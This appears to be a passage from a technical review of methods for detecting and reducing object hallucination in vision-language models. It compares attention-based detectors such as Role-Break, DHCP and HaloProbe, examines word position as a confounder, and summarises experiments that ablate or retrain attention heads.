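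The Role-Break detector uses each head's attention to all four sources, not only the image. Because the four shares sum to 1, three numbers can describe them fully. Wang and colleagues, in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, use logarithms of ratios between the shares. One of the three compares the image with the prompt text:

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{2}{3}}\,\ln\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{img}}}{\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{sys}}\,\pi_{\mathrm{txt}}}}\right)$$

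If a head usually gives 0.50 of its attention to the system prompt, 0.20 to the image and 0.10 to the user's text, *u* is −0.09. If the shares for a new word are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.10, *u* falls to −0.61. The other two numbers compare the system prompt with the user's text, and the model's own output with everything else.

The researchers standardise each number against the head's baseline. A logistic regression then multiplies each deviation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Over six models and four benchmarks, AUROC averaged 93.2%:

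- 96.5% on POPE
- 97.4% on AMBER, whose yes/no questions also cover attributes and relations
- 94.6% on COCO captions
- 84.4% on M-HalDetect, a set of captions in which experts marked the unsupported passages

The score is lowest on M-HalDetect, the benchmark with expert labels on free text. Those labels cover more than objects, so the task is broader as well as harder.

Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the detector separately. The figures below are AUROC averaged over the same six models.

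| Version | POPE | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete detector | 96.5% | 94.6% |
| Image share only | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| User's text share only | 96.1% | 91.7% |
| Model's own output share only | 88.5% | 91.2% |
| System prompt share only | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| First quarter of the layers | 79.1% | 91.9% |
| Middle half | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| Last quarter | 95.5% | 90.2% |

Each head's image share accounts for most of the performance, and the other three sources add only 1.1 and 1.4 points on these two benchmarks. The layer results depend on the task. On captions, the first quarter of the layers does slightly better than the last quarter, similar to Jiang and colleagues' finding that the first five layers did better than the last five. On POPE, the first quarter is by far the weakest. Word position may explain why attention in the early layers is more informative for captions than for POPE,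 since every POPE answer comes at the start of the model's output.

Keeping the heads separate improves the detector more than any other step. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, AUROC was 82.7% with the shares averaged over each layer's heads and 92.6% with one set of shares per head. Subtracting each head's baseline and dividing by its standard deviation left the score at 92.6%, as expected, because a linear classifier can absorb such rescaling into its weights. The log ratios raised it to only 93.1%. The detector's accuracy is therefore evidence that individual heads carry information about hallucination, but not separate evidence that hallucination consists of departures from a head's usual role. Wang and colleagues describe the rescaling and log ratios as aids to interpretation.

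Where attention falls is also informative, though slightly less so. When the researchers replaced the shares with a measure of how concentrated each head's attention was, AUROC on the same captions was 90.4%, compared with 91.9% for the image share alone.

Information useful for detecting hallucinations also exists outside attention patterns. A linear classifier that read only the last layer's vector scored 88.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. It scored 97.3% on Qwen3.5-9B's captions, compared with 96.0% for the Role-Break detector.

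### Full attention maps

DHCP keeps a separate attention weight for each head and image location. Zhang and colleagues average each weight over the words of the answer and feed all the averages to a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this network has about 75 million parameters, compared with 3,073 for the Role-Break detector.

To train such a large network, Zhang and colleagues wrote 326,448 questions in the style of POPE about 18,136 COCO images, and a further 81,612 test questions about other images. They labelled any wrong answer as a hallucination, so wrongly denying that an object is present also counts. LLaVA-1.5-7B was wrong on 13% of the test questions. The detector caught 85.9% of these errors, and 82.5% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

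Reversing the flagged answers greatly improved the model's accuracy on the official POPE questions:

| POPE questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With flagged answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Popular | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Adversarial | 85.2% | 95.2% |

Popular questions are harder than random ones for the model itself, but they become the easiest after the reversal. In popular sampling, questions about absent objects repeatedly use the same few common object types. The network may have learned to recognise those questions from the attention maps, which would help on POPE but would not detect hallucination in general.

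The detector's mistakes also suggest that it partly measures the model's uncertainty. On popular questions, Zhang and colleagues compared the correct answers that DHCP had flagged with those it had not. The average difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" was 0.49 for the flagged answers and 0.79 for the others. (They do not name the model, but the error rates best fit InstructBLIP-7B.) They argue that many of the flagged answers were lucky guesses, so a warning was justified. This is plausible, but the entropy of the answer could provide a similar warning without a 75-million-parameter detector.

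DHCP is less precise on captions, because it averages attention over the whole caption and predicts only whether the caption contains a hallucination. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, 52% of all captions contained a hallucination, compared with 74% of the captions the detector flagged. Zhang and colleagues note that two hallucinated tokens in a 50-token caption have little influence on the average. They show one example in which the same detector picked out individual tokens, but they do not measure how often this works.

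### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Wen and colleagues report an AUROC of 60.7% for DHCP on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, while *Role-Break in Attention Heads* reports 93.8%. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector that reads the output vectors of attention heads, reports 94.9% for LLaVA-1.5. The reported scores of simple baselines also vary between papers.

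| Detector and task | Wen and colleagues | *Role-Break* | *VIB-Probe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHCP, POPE | 60.7% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| DHCP, COCO captions | 81.8% | 82.0% | 74.1% |
| Token probability, POPE | 79.2% | 93.3% | 64.3% |
| Token probability, COCO captions | 71.5% | 48.6% | 54.5% |
| Entropy, POPE | 81.1% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Entropy, COCO captions | 72.6% | 48.2% | 58.9% |

Even the ranking of the methods changes from column to column. On POPE, token probability beats DHCP by 18.5 points in the first column but trails it by 30.6 points in the last.

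Differences in the amount of training data and in the input probably contribute to the gap for DHCP. Wen and colleagues had only 9,000 POPE questions for training, of which the model would answer perhaps 1,200 wrongly. At least in their caption experiments, they also averaged the heads before passing the maps to DHCP, which removes the information that mattered most in the Role-Break ablations.

The third difference is which answers are labelled. Wen and colleagues appear to judge the answers the model gave. The Role-Break labels instead come from supplied answers, one "Yes" and one "No" per question. Wang and colleagues took this set-up from earlier work, including *VIB-Probe*.

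Supplying both answers to each question makes the detection task easier. In the Role-Break tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 86.4% of POPE questions correctly. A rule that flags whichever answer the model assigns the lower probability would therefore classify 86.4% of the supplied answers correctly, because it classifies both answers correctly whenever the model is right and neither when the model is wrong. Yet it would miss every error the model actually makes, because it always accepts the answer the model would give.

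Wang and colleagues also tested whether the detector used another shortcut, simply recognising which answer they had supplied. It reached 96.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B with only the "Yes" cases and 96.9% with only the "No" cases, while a classifier given just the supplied answer scored 50%. These controls rule out that shortcut, but the detector may still rely mostly on which answer the model itself would give.

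The researchers' correction test suggests that a detector can score very high on supplied answers but have little ability to find a model's own mistakes. When they reversed the answers that the detector flagged, InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy on POPE rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, even though the detector's AUROC was 95.9%. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved more, from 86.4% to 89.3%, a net reduction of about a fifth in its errors.

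The choice of protocol does not fully explain why scores differ between papers. Entropy on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions scores 72.6% in one paper and 48.2% in another, although it involves no trained detector and no supplied "yes" or "no". Neither paper explains the difference. This variation makes comparisons that mix published figures unreliable, including the one by Zohrabi and colleagues, who tested HaloProbe on their own 500 COCO images and took the other detectors' scores from earlier papers. Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided that each method had enough training data.

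### Performance on new data and new models

DHCP loses much of its accuracy on data unlike its training set. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on COCO questions and tested it on images from another collection, GQA, recall for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 85.9% to 56.1% and precision from 82.5% to 36.4%, so nearly two in three warnings were false. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ImageNet pictures, adding two more image collections to the training data raised precision modestly, from 45.4% to 52.0%.

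Wen and colleagues trained their detector on either POPE or Pascal VOC questions and tested it on the other. The last column gives entropy's AUROC on the test data, taken from their main results.

| Model | Training → test | Transferred | Trained on test dataset | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE → VOC | 86.7% | 94.9% | 85.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VOC → POPE | 74.8% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
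| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE → VOC | 87.6% | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VOC → POPE | 74.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | POPE → VOC | 82.6% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | VOC → POPE | 75.5% | 81.1% | 83.2% |

The detector loses between 4.5 and 10.2 points when transferred. It still beats DHCP in all six cases, which Wen and colleagues present as evidence that it captures more general signs of hallucination. But entropy, which needs no training, does better than the transferred detector in five of the six. Wen and colleagues also report that DHCP on LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65.9% on POPE after training on VOC, but only 60.7% after training on POPE itself. Their POPE training probably went badly, which makes DHCP a weak baseline there.

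All these detectors transfer between sets of yes/no questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained DHCP on COCO captions and tested it on another set of photographs, Flickr30k. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 53.2% of the captions DHCP flagged contained a hallucination, compared with 36.1% of all captions. Neither group tested whether a detector trained on questions works on captions.

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* and its supplement report no tests of transfer between datasets. The detector is trained on part of each benchmark and tested on different images from the same benchmark. With 50 grounded and 50 hallucinated answers for training, it reaches 93.6% on POPE for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so retraining it for a new task would require few examples. Retraining may well be necessary, because the overall effect for image attention reverses direction between captions and POPE.

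New model designs also make drift harder to measure. According to its developer, Qwen, Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers arranged in eight blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. A Gated DeltaNet layer updates a running summary of the sequence and does not produce a separate softmax weight for every earlier token, so only every fourth layer has the usual attention maps. One could calculate seven drift values between those eight layers' maps, but each would span four layers, so neither the 31-value profile nor a detector trained on it can be applied directly to this model.

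The Role-Break detector adapts more easily because it treats each attention head separately. With only 128 heads and 384 inputs, it reached 97.7% on POPE and 96.0% on COCO captions for Qwen3.5-9B.

### What a high AUROC means for a caption

AUROC does not depend on how rare hallucinations are, but the number of false alarms does. Suppose a model writes 200 captions that mention five objects each, and one mention in ten is hallucinated, which gives 100 hallucinated and 900 grounded mentions. Suppose also that a detector has an AUROC of 93% and its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

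| Threshold | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 of 100 | 96 of 900 | 45% |
| Strict | 41 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 82% |

The lenient threshold produces about one false alarm for every two captions, and more than half of its warnings are wrong. The strict threshold reduces false alarms to about one for every 22 captions, but the detector misses most hallucinations.

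The Role-Break detector's results on MiniGPT-4 show the same effect. Its AUROC is almost the same on POPE (93.1%) as on COCO captions (94.0%). Its AUPRC is 93.0% on POPE, where half of the supplied answers are wrong by design, but only 73.7% on captions, where most objects are real.

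## Tests of whether word position explains the signal

As a caption gets longer, each head divides its attention between the image and more text, so attention to the image tends to fall. Hallucinated objects also tend to appear later in captions than real ones. Low image attention may therefore indicate only that a word comes late in the caption, in which case a detector that relies on it measures little more than word position.

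The words a model predicts show a similar trend. *NoLan* (2026) compares a model's next-word probabilities with and without the image. The two sets of probabilities generally became more alike later in the response, which suggests that the image matters less to later words. The comparison uses KL divergence between word probabilities rather than attention maps, so it does not measure drift.

### A gap that reverses at fixed positions

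Zohrabi and colleagues examined the effect of position in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images. For each object mention, they averaged attention over layers 5 to 18, all heads, and the 20 image tokens with the most attention. Over whole captions, grounded tokens had higher average attention than hallucinated ones, as Jiang and colleagues had found with SVAR. But at most positions, hallucinated tokens had at least as much attention as grounded tokens at the same position.

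This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that appears within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. An invented example shows how it can happen:

| Tokens | Attention early in caption | Attention late in caption | Share of tokens that are early | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0.30 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.27 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.17 | 20% | 0.20 |

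The hallucinated tokens have more attention than the grounded tokens both early (0.32 vs. 0.30) and late (0.17 vs. 0.15). But 80% of the hallucinated tokens are late, when attention is low for every word, while only 20% of the grounded tokens are. The pooled average is therefore lower for hallucinated tokens (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.20) than for grounded tokens (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.27).

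On average, hallucinated words did not have less attention to the image than other words at the same position. Position could still be part of the mechanism, since a longer caption may draw attention away from the image and the weaker attention may then cause the error. Holding position fixed would hide that effect. However, attention also varies between words at the same position, so if weak attention caused errors, the comparison should still show a difference. The lack of one is fairly strong evidence against the simplest causal account, although an average over heads can hide opposite changes, and the 20 most attended image tokens may include attention sinks.

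### First mentions and repeats

At the same point in a caption, models attended slightly more to the image for hallucinated tokens than for grounded ones. Position does not explain this difference, which Zohrabi and colleagues trace to a second confounder, whether the caption has already mentioned the object. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they repeat it. They also repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, which they usually mention only once.

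Suppose that late in a caption, first mentions have an attention of 0.18 and repeats 0.13, whether or not the object is real. If 80% of hallucinated tokens and 40% of grounded tokens are first mentions, the hallucinated tokens average 0.17 and the grounded tokens 0.15. These are the late averages in the table above, and the difference comes entirely from the mix of first mentions and repeats. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B largely disappeared.

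For first mentions, attention to the image in the first ten layers fell quickly as the caption went on and hardly differed between real and hallucinated objects. In the last ten layers, it was fairly stable and was higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones. *Same Attention, Different Truths* found no difference in layers 19 to 26, which partly overlap with the last ten. Neither result fits the idea that the model hallucinates because it attends too little to the image in its later layers.

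### What individual heads add

A classifier trained on ordinary captions can learn position as a shortcut and neglect the model's internal signals. Zohrabi and colleagues designed their detector, HaloProbe, to prevent this. It has two parts:

1. A network with 4,102 inputs, mostly attention values for individual heads, learns from resampled data. For any given position and repetition count, half of the training tokens are grounded and half hallucinated, so neither feature predicts the label by itself. The network's output, *f*, is the probability that a token is grounded.
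2. A much smaller network learns from the original data how often tokens are grounded, given only their position and repetition count. Its output is *g*.

Because the classes are balanced in the first network's training data, the ratio *f*/(1 − *f*) estimates how much more likely the internal signals are for a grounded token than for a hallucinated one at the same position. Bayes' rule then combines the two outputs into the probability that the token is grounded:

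$$p=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

For example, an *f* of 0.40 is weak evidence of hallucination. The combined probability that the object is real is 93% early in a caption, where *g* might be 0.95, and 50% late in the caption, where *g* might be 0.60.

HaloProbe has an AUROC of 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. To find out what each kind of input contributes, the researchers replaced some of the inputs with random noise:

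| Inputs kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position, repetition and first mention | 81.7% |
| The same, plus the model's confidence in the word | 82.8% |
| The same three, plus attention | 92.9% |
| Attention and confidence only | 92.1% |
| All | 93.5% |

Adding attention to position, repetition and first mention improves the prediction of hallucination by 11.2 percentage points. Average image attention may provide little information about hallucination at a fixed position, but the pattern across 1,024 heads provides a good deal.

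A second test removed the advantage of position from the test data as well, by using equal numbers of grounded and hallucinated tokens at each position. The AUROC of the first network fell from 92.3% to 87.7%. The lower figure is the best available estimate of how well head-level signals work without help from position. It slightly overstates how well attention alone works, because the network also received the model's confidence in the word and the test data were not balanced for repetition.

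Balanced training had almost no effect on this score. A network trained on the original data reached 87.6% on the same balanced test. Its accuracy was lower, at 72.5% compared with 77.6% for the network trained on balanced data, so balanced training seems mainly to have improved the threshold the network uses to separate the two classes.

The hardest test reversed the usual order, with hallucinated tokens from positions 10 to 30 and grounded ones from positions 110 to 130. HaloProbe averaged 62.3% accuracy across the two groups, and a conventionally trained classifier averaged 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. HaloProbe's poor result may be partly by design, since *g* favours "grounded" early in a caption and "hallucinated" late. Still, a detector with an AUROC above 90% on ordinary captions can do little better than guess when hallucinated tokens come before grounded ones.

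The 11.2 points warrant caution for two reasons. Half of the attention inputs come from the step after the model has chosen the object's name, so some of the signal may arise after the error. Attention at that step also depends on the word itself. Even with position controlled, the network could therefore learn that "handbag" is wrong more often than "person", which would help it detect hallucinations without any evidence from the particular image.

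### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested a position baseline that scores each object by how many tokens into the caption its name first appears. They compared it with seven detectors on six models' captions of 5,000 COCO images, then repeated the comparison on Objects365, another annotated photo collection. Since they used only first mentions, repeated mentions could not affect the results. The table gives the AUROC of position and SVAR.

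| Model | COCO: position | COCO: SVAR | Objects365: position | Objects365: SVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 81.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 81.4% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 79.3% | 56.8% | 71.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 81.0% | 62.3% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 56.2% | 61.9% |

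For both LLaVA models, counting tokens works better than measuring image attention. Dividing the position by the caption's length raises the score for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO to 84.7%, the highest of any method tested on that model, but this requires the finished caption. PAS, which measures attention to the words already written, scores 84.0%.

Position is less informative for the last three models, and SVAR beats it by 4 to 5.4 points on COCO. For Qwen3-VL-8B on Objects365, position is only slightly better than guessing, while SVAR reaches 71.5%, so image attention must carry information beyond position in that model. Not all newer models show this advantage. On COCO captions from Qwen3.5-9B, SVAR scores 78.7% and position 78.3%.

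### Changing the text before a word

Two scores can be equally accurate without measuring the same thing. To find out whether detectors respond to position itself, Chen and colleagues edited the captions. They took objects from the fifth sentence onwards and recalculated each detector's score after one of two changes:

- They removed all the complete sentences before the one with the object. This moves the object closer to the start but also removes what the earlier sentences said.
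- They replaced those sentences with generic ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the content but leaves the object in about the same place.

The difference between the two results estimates the effect of position. If removal lowers a hallucination score by 1.00 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for the other 0.93, or 93% of the drop.

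That figure was for SVAR in LLaVA-1.5-13B. It was 98% for PAS, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. The last two compare the vector of the object's name with the vectors of image tokens instead of using attention weights. InterConf did not change, because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption.

The 93% describes why the score moves when the text changes. It doesn't mean that 93% of SVAR's accuracy comes from position, since a score could fall steadily through a caption and still separate real from hallucinated objects at every point. To measure what attention adds, the researchers trained logistic regressions on position and then included more detectors in stages. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, AUPRC changed as follows:

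| Inputs | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| Plus SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| Plus GLSim and Contextual Lens | 0.61 |
| Plus InterConf | 0.66 |
| Plus token probability and entropy | 0.71 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two attention scores, SVAR and PAS, add no useful information to word position in this model. The other detectors do, even token probability and entropy, which are weak on their own. In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, however, SVAR and PAS improved substantially on position alone.

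This does not contradict the 11.2 points that attention added in HaloProbe, which keeps the heads separate, whereas SVAR and PAS average over them.

### Detecting hallucinations without the image

A detector that checks words against the picture should fail when the picture is removed. Chen and colleagues kept the original captions and labels but gave the model a blank grey image and recalculated the scores. InterConf, token probability and entropy fell to about chance or below, and GLSim and Contextual Lens ended just above chance. SVAR and PAS hardly changed in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B.

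In these three models, SVAR can identify objects missing from a photograph even when the model never received the photograph. The information has to come from the caption, and word position is the obvious candidate. SVAR performed worse without the image in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which again suggests that it measures more than position in those two models. It was less sensitive to the image in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3-VL-8B.

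The researchers also sorted the hallucinations, classing an error as language-based if the model still predicted the absent object at the same point in the caption when given the blank image, and as image-sensitive if it did not. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five detectors that use internal signals beat token probability and entropy on language-based errors, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC, but had no consistent advantage on image-sensitive errors. High overall scores may therefore depend on how many of a model's errors come from language priors.

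### When hallucinations come first

Word position may help detect hallucinations because of the order in which models describe a scene. Chen and colleagues suggest that models start with large, prominent objects and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until later. On this account, errors occur late because the objects mentioned there are difficult to see, not because late position causes them.

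To change the order in which objects appeared in the captions, researchers asked the models to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see elements first, then the most prominent objects. Hallucinations moved towards the start of the captions. The researchers compared performance only on objects that appeared in both the new and the original captions, so that differences in which objects were mentioned would not explain the result.

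With LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell nearly to chance, behind InterConf, GLSim and Contextual Lens. Position did no better than token probability and entropy. The drop was also large with LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, but smaller with the other three models. Someone using such a model to find a small object or to compensate for poor eyesight might well give a similar instruction, and a warning based on SVAR would then be little use.

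### What this means for layer-to-layer drift

None of these experiments measured the KL divergence between adjacent layers, which is neither one of the seven Princeton detectors nor an input to HaloProbe. Wen and colleagues compare their drift detector with six others, but not with a baseline based on word position. They balance grounded and hallucinated examples during training, which corrects for the rarity of hallucinations, but most of the hallucinated examples still come late in the caption.

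Drift avoids the most direct effect of position, because rescaling the maps removes any change in total image attention. But position could still affect drift in other ways:

- Heads may lose image attention at different rates. Those that keep the most then dominate the layer's average map, so the map can change even if no head shifts its focus within the image.
- Later objects may be smaller. Attention might take more layers to settle on a real but distant cup than on a bus in the foreground.

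In a rough comparison between two papers, drift's apparent lead over word position is only one to two points, which suggests why the control for position matters. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, drift alone scored 85.7% in the tests by Wen and colleagues. Position scored 83.4% in the tests by Chen and colleagues, or 84.7% when divided by caption length. The two sets of captions are probably similar, because SVAR scored 80.9% in the first paper and 81.1% in the second, and the scores for token probability and entropy also agree to within a point.

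This comparison is very uncertain because GLSim scored 52.9% in one paper and 83.5% in the other. Even if the lead is that small, drift and position might detect different errors, so adding drift to a detector that already uses position might improve it a lot. The published scores are not enough to tell whether this is the case or whether the drift profile is mostly an indirect measure of position.

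Measures of how scattered attention is can be more exposed. Nguyen and colleagues calculate an attention dispersion score for each layer. They take the tenth of image tokens with the most attention, group neighbouring ones into regions and discard the smallest regions. The score is

$$\mathrm{ADS}=(1-m)\,\hat H$$

where *m* is the total attention on the remaining regions and *Ĥ* measures how evenly attention is spread over the rest of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier using this score from every layer had an F1 score of 77% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 73% for both InternVL-2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

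The published formula does not rescale the map before calculating *m*, so the score rises whenever total image attention falls. Suppose 60% of the image's attention is on the main regions and *Ĥ* is 0.9. If the image gets 0.30 of the layer's attention, *m* is 0.18 and the score is 0.74. If it gets 0.15, distributed across the image in the same way, *m* is 0.09 and the score is 0.82. Attention for a late word will therefore tend to look more scattered even if the model attends to the same places in the same proportions.

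### Position in the Role-Break results

The evidence for Role-Break is stronger on this point, but only for the analysis, in which Wang and colleagues matched tokens by position. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the whole phenomenon.

They did not test the detector in the same way. In a separate analysis of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, they matched tokens by the overall size of their departures, and a classifier using the full pattern still scored 89.8%. This matching did not control for word position, because tokens with departures of similar size can come from very different parts of a caption.

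The detector's inputs can easily reveal a word's position because they include each head's attention to the model's own output, which can rise as the caption gets longer. This attention share alone gave an average AUROC of 91.2% on COCO captions. PAS, which is much the same measure averaged over heads, depended almost entirely on position in the editing experiment. Some of the detector's 94.6% on captions may therefore come from position, and a test on position-balanced captions would show how much.

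### Yes/no answers as a partial control

In POPE, the model's answer is at the start of its output, so position barely varies and cannot help a detector. The scores that Wen and colleagues report for SVAR show what image attention can do under these conditions:

| Model | COCO captions | POPE | Pascal VOC questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.9% | 70.2% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.2% | 70.1% | 67.0% |
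| InternVL-2.5-4B | 82.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% |

All six scores on questions are above 50%, so the amount of image attention is informative even when position is not. Five are lower than the same model's score on captions, as expected if position helps on captions. The exception is LLaVA-1.5-7B on Pascal VOC, where SVAR scores higher on questions than on captions, so position cannot be the only difference between the tasks.

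HaloProbe also works on yes/no questions. When Zohrabi and colleagues used it to choose LLaVA-1.5's final answers to POPE questions about COCO images, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.7%, cutting errors by about 30%. HaloProbe had access to the model's confidence as well as its attention, so the gain isn't due to attention alone.

The control is partial because the task changes along with the position. Wang and colleagues also found that the overall effect of image attention reverses direction between POPE and captions. A detector could therefore work well on POPE by using one pattern of attention and on captions by using word position. For drift, there isn't even this partial evidence, because no drift-only score exists for POPE.

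### A test that would separate drift from position

The experiment needs no new method. At the rate of hallucination that Jiang and colleagues observed in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the captions of 5,000 COCO images would contain about 4,600 hallucinated tokens, enough for close matching. A suitable design would have four steps:

1. Calculate the 31 drift values at the position that predicts each object's name, using only first mentions, and record image attention, position and caption length.
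2. Match each hallucinated token with a grounded one at nearly the same position, and where possible with the same word, such as an absent "chair" in one caption and a real "chair" in another. Then compare the two drift profiles layer by layer.
3. Train one detector on position, caption length and the object's name, a second that adds image attention, and a third that also adds drift. Test all three on captions with equal numbers of grounded and hallucinated tokens at each position.
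4. Repeat the test with the prompt that asks for small objects first, and with a blank image in place of the original.

The matching should include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because that model showed the excess drift around layers 8 to 16. If the excess disappears between matched tokens, the published profile mainly reflects where hallucinated objects occur in captions. If it remains, and the third detector beats the second, drift adds information beyond position and the amount of image attention.

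## Experiments that change the attention

To find out whether a pattern of attention causes hallucination, researchers have to change the attention and see what the model does. If drift causes the model to mention objects that aren't in the image, undoing the drift should remove those mentions without removing mentions of real objects. Introducing drift at a word that names a real object should make a false object more likely.

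The cleanest experiment would keep the caption fixed up to the word in question and change only the drift. For example, a researcher could replace one layer's attention map with the previous layer's map, making the drift between them zero, and record how much the probability of "bench" falls. A control would insert a random map with the same total image attention. None of the studies below runs this experiment. They switch off heads, raise attention to the image or lower attention to the text. Most then let the model write a new caption, which may be shorter or describe different things.

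### Switching off parts of the model

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, came closest to a controlled test, because they kept the captions fixed. They set the output of one component of LLaVA-1.5-7B to zero, a procedure called ablation, and measured how far the probability of each hallucinated word fell. The influence of component *c* is the average fall:

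$$I_c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{H}}\left[P_M(y_t)-P_{M\setminus c}(y_t)\right]$$

Here 𝓗 is the set of positions of the *m* hallucinated words, *P<sub>M</sub>* is the full model's probability for each word, and *P<sub>M∖c</sub>* is the probability without the component. If an ablation lowers the probability of "bench" from 0.40 to 0.30 and that of "fork" from 0.50 to 0.48, the component's influence is 0.06.

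One study used captions of 1,500 COCO images and first compared the two main parts of each layer: the attention module, which contains all the heads, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Ablating an attention module had about 3.5 times as much influence on average as ablating an MLP, although the attention module has half as many parameters.

This doesn't show that attention is at fault, because attention modules carry all the information that passes between tokens, and removing one probably disrupts correct words too. To find heads that matter specifically for hallucination, the researchers subtracted each head's influence on non-hallucinated words from its influence on hallucinated ones. They report that selecting heads without this subtraction did not work well.

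"Hallucination heads" are the heads with the highest scores. The top 20 are mostly in the middle and deeper layers, but so are the 20 with the lowest scores, so layer alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. They differ more in how they divide their attention between text and image. Excluding the system prompt, the hallucination heads gave 4.75 times as much attention to text as to the image, compared with 1.35 times for the lowest-scoring heads.

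The bias towards text seems to come from Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the top hallucination head, the two models' attention maps over the generated text had a cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for the head at the other extreme. When the researchers repeated LLaVA's training on images and instructions, the attention of the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly.

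### Less attention to text, or more to the image

Yang and colleagues tested whether the hallucination heads' bias towards text contributes to hallucination by changing attention weights directly while the model described 500 new COCO images. Scaling down these heads' attention to text reduced CHAIR<sub>I</sub> more than the same change in random heads did. Scaling up the hallucination heads' attention to the image by up to 3.5 times had no useful effect.

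This experiment is the best evidence in these studies that a particular use of attention contributes to hallucination. The researchers chose the heads on one set of images and tested them on another, and the comparison with random heads shows that the result depends on which heads they changed. But the edit changes how much attention goes to text, not where attention falls within the image, so the result supports language priors as an explanation more than visual drift.

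Removing all text attention from these heads also lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written captions, by up to about one point. The researchers' final method removes text attention only at steps where more than 40% of a head's attention goes to text. Applied to 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 51.8% to 29.6% and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 13.3% to 8.0%. With 10 heads in MiniGPT-4, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell much less, from 40.6% to 35.2%.

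The method also lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> on images of objects outside COCO's categories, from 43.2% to 35.6%. The model's total score on MM-Vet, which tests broader skills such as reading text and spatial awareness, rose from 31.4 to 34.3. Just making the model say less would probably not raise that score.

### Retraining selected heads

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* uses ablation to choose heads for retraining. The researchers began with heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose image attention drops around hallucinated words, then ablated these and some other heads one at a time. They kept the 32 heads, spread over 19 layers, whose ablation most changed the log probability of hallucinated words. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not subtract the effect on real objects, so some of the 32 may matter for naming objects of any kind.

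They made two changes based on these heads. The first is an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which they trained to prefer human COCO captions to the model's own hallucinated ones. The second lowers the scores of all object words whenever the heads' average image attention is below 8%, without changing the attention itself. At 3%, for example, it subtracts 0.5 from each object word's score, which reduces the word's odds relative to non-object words by 39%. The penalty is the same for every object, so it cannot favour a bus that is in the image over a bench that isn't.

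On 400 COCO images that they had not used for selection or training, the results were as follows:

| Method | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Penalty only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

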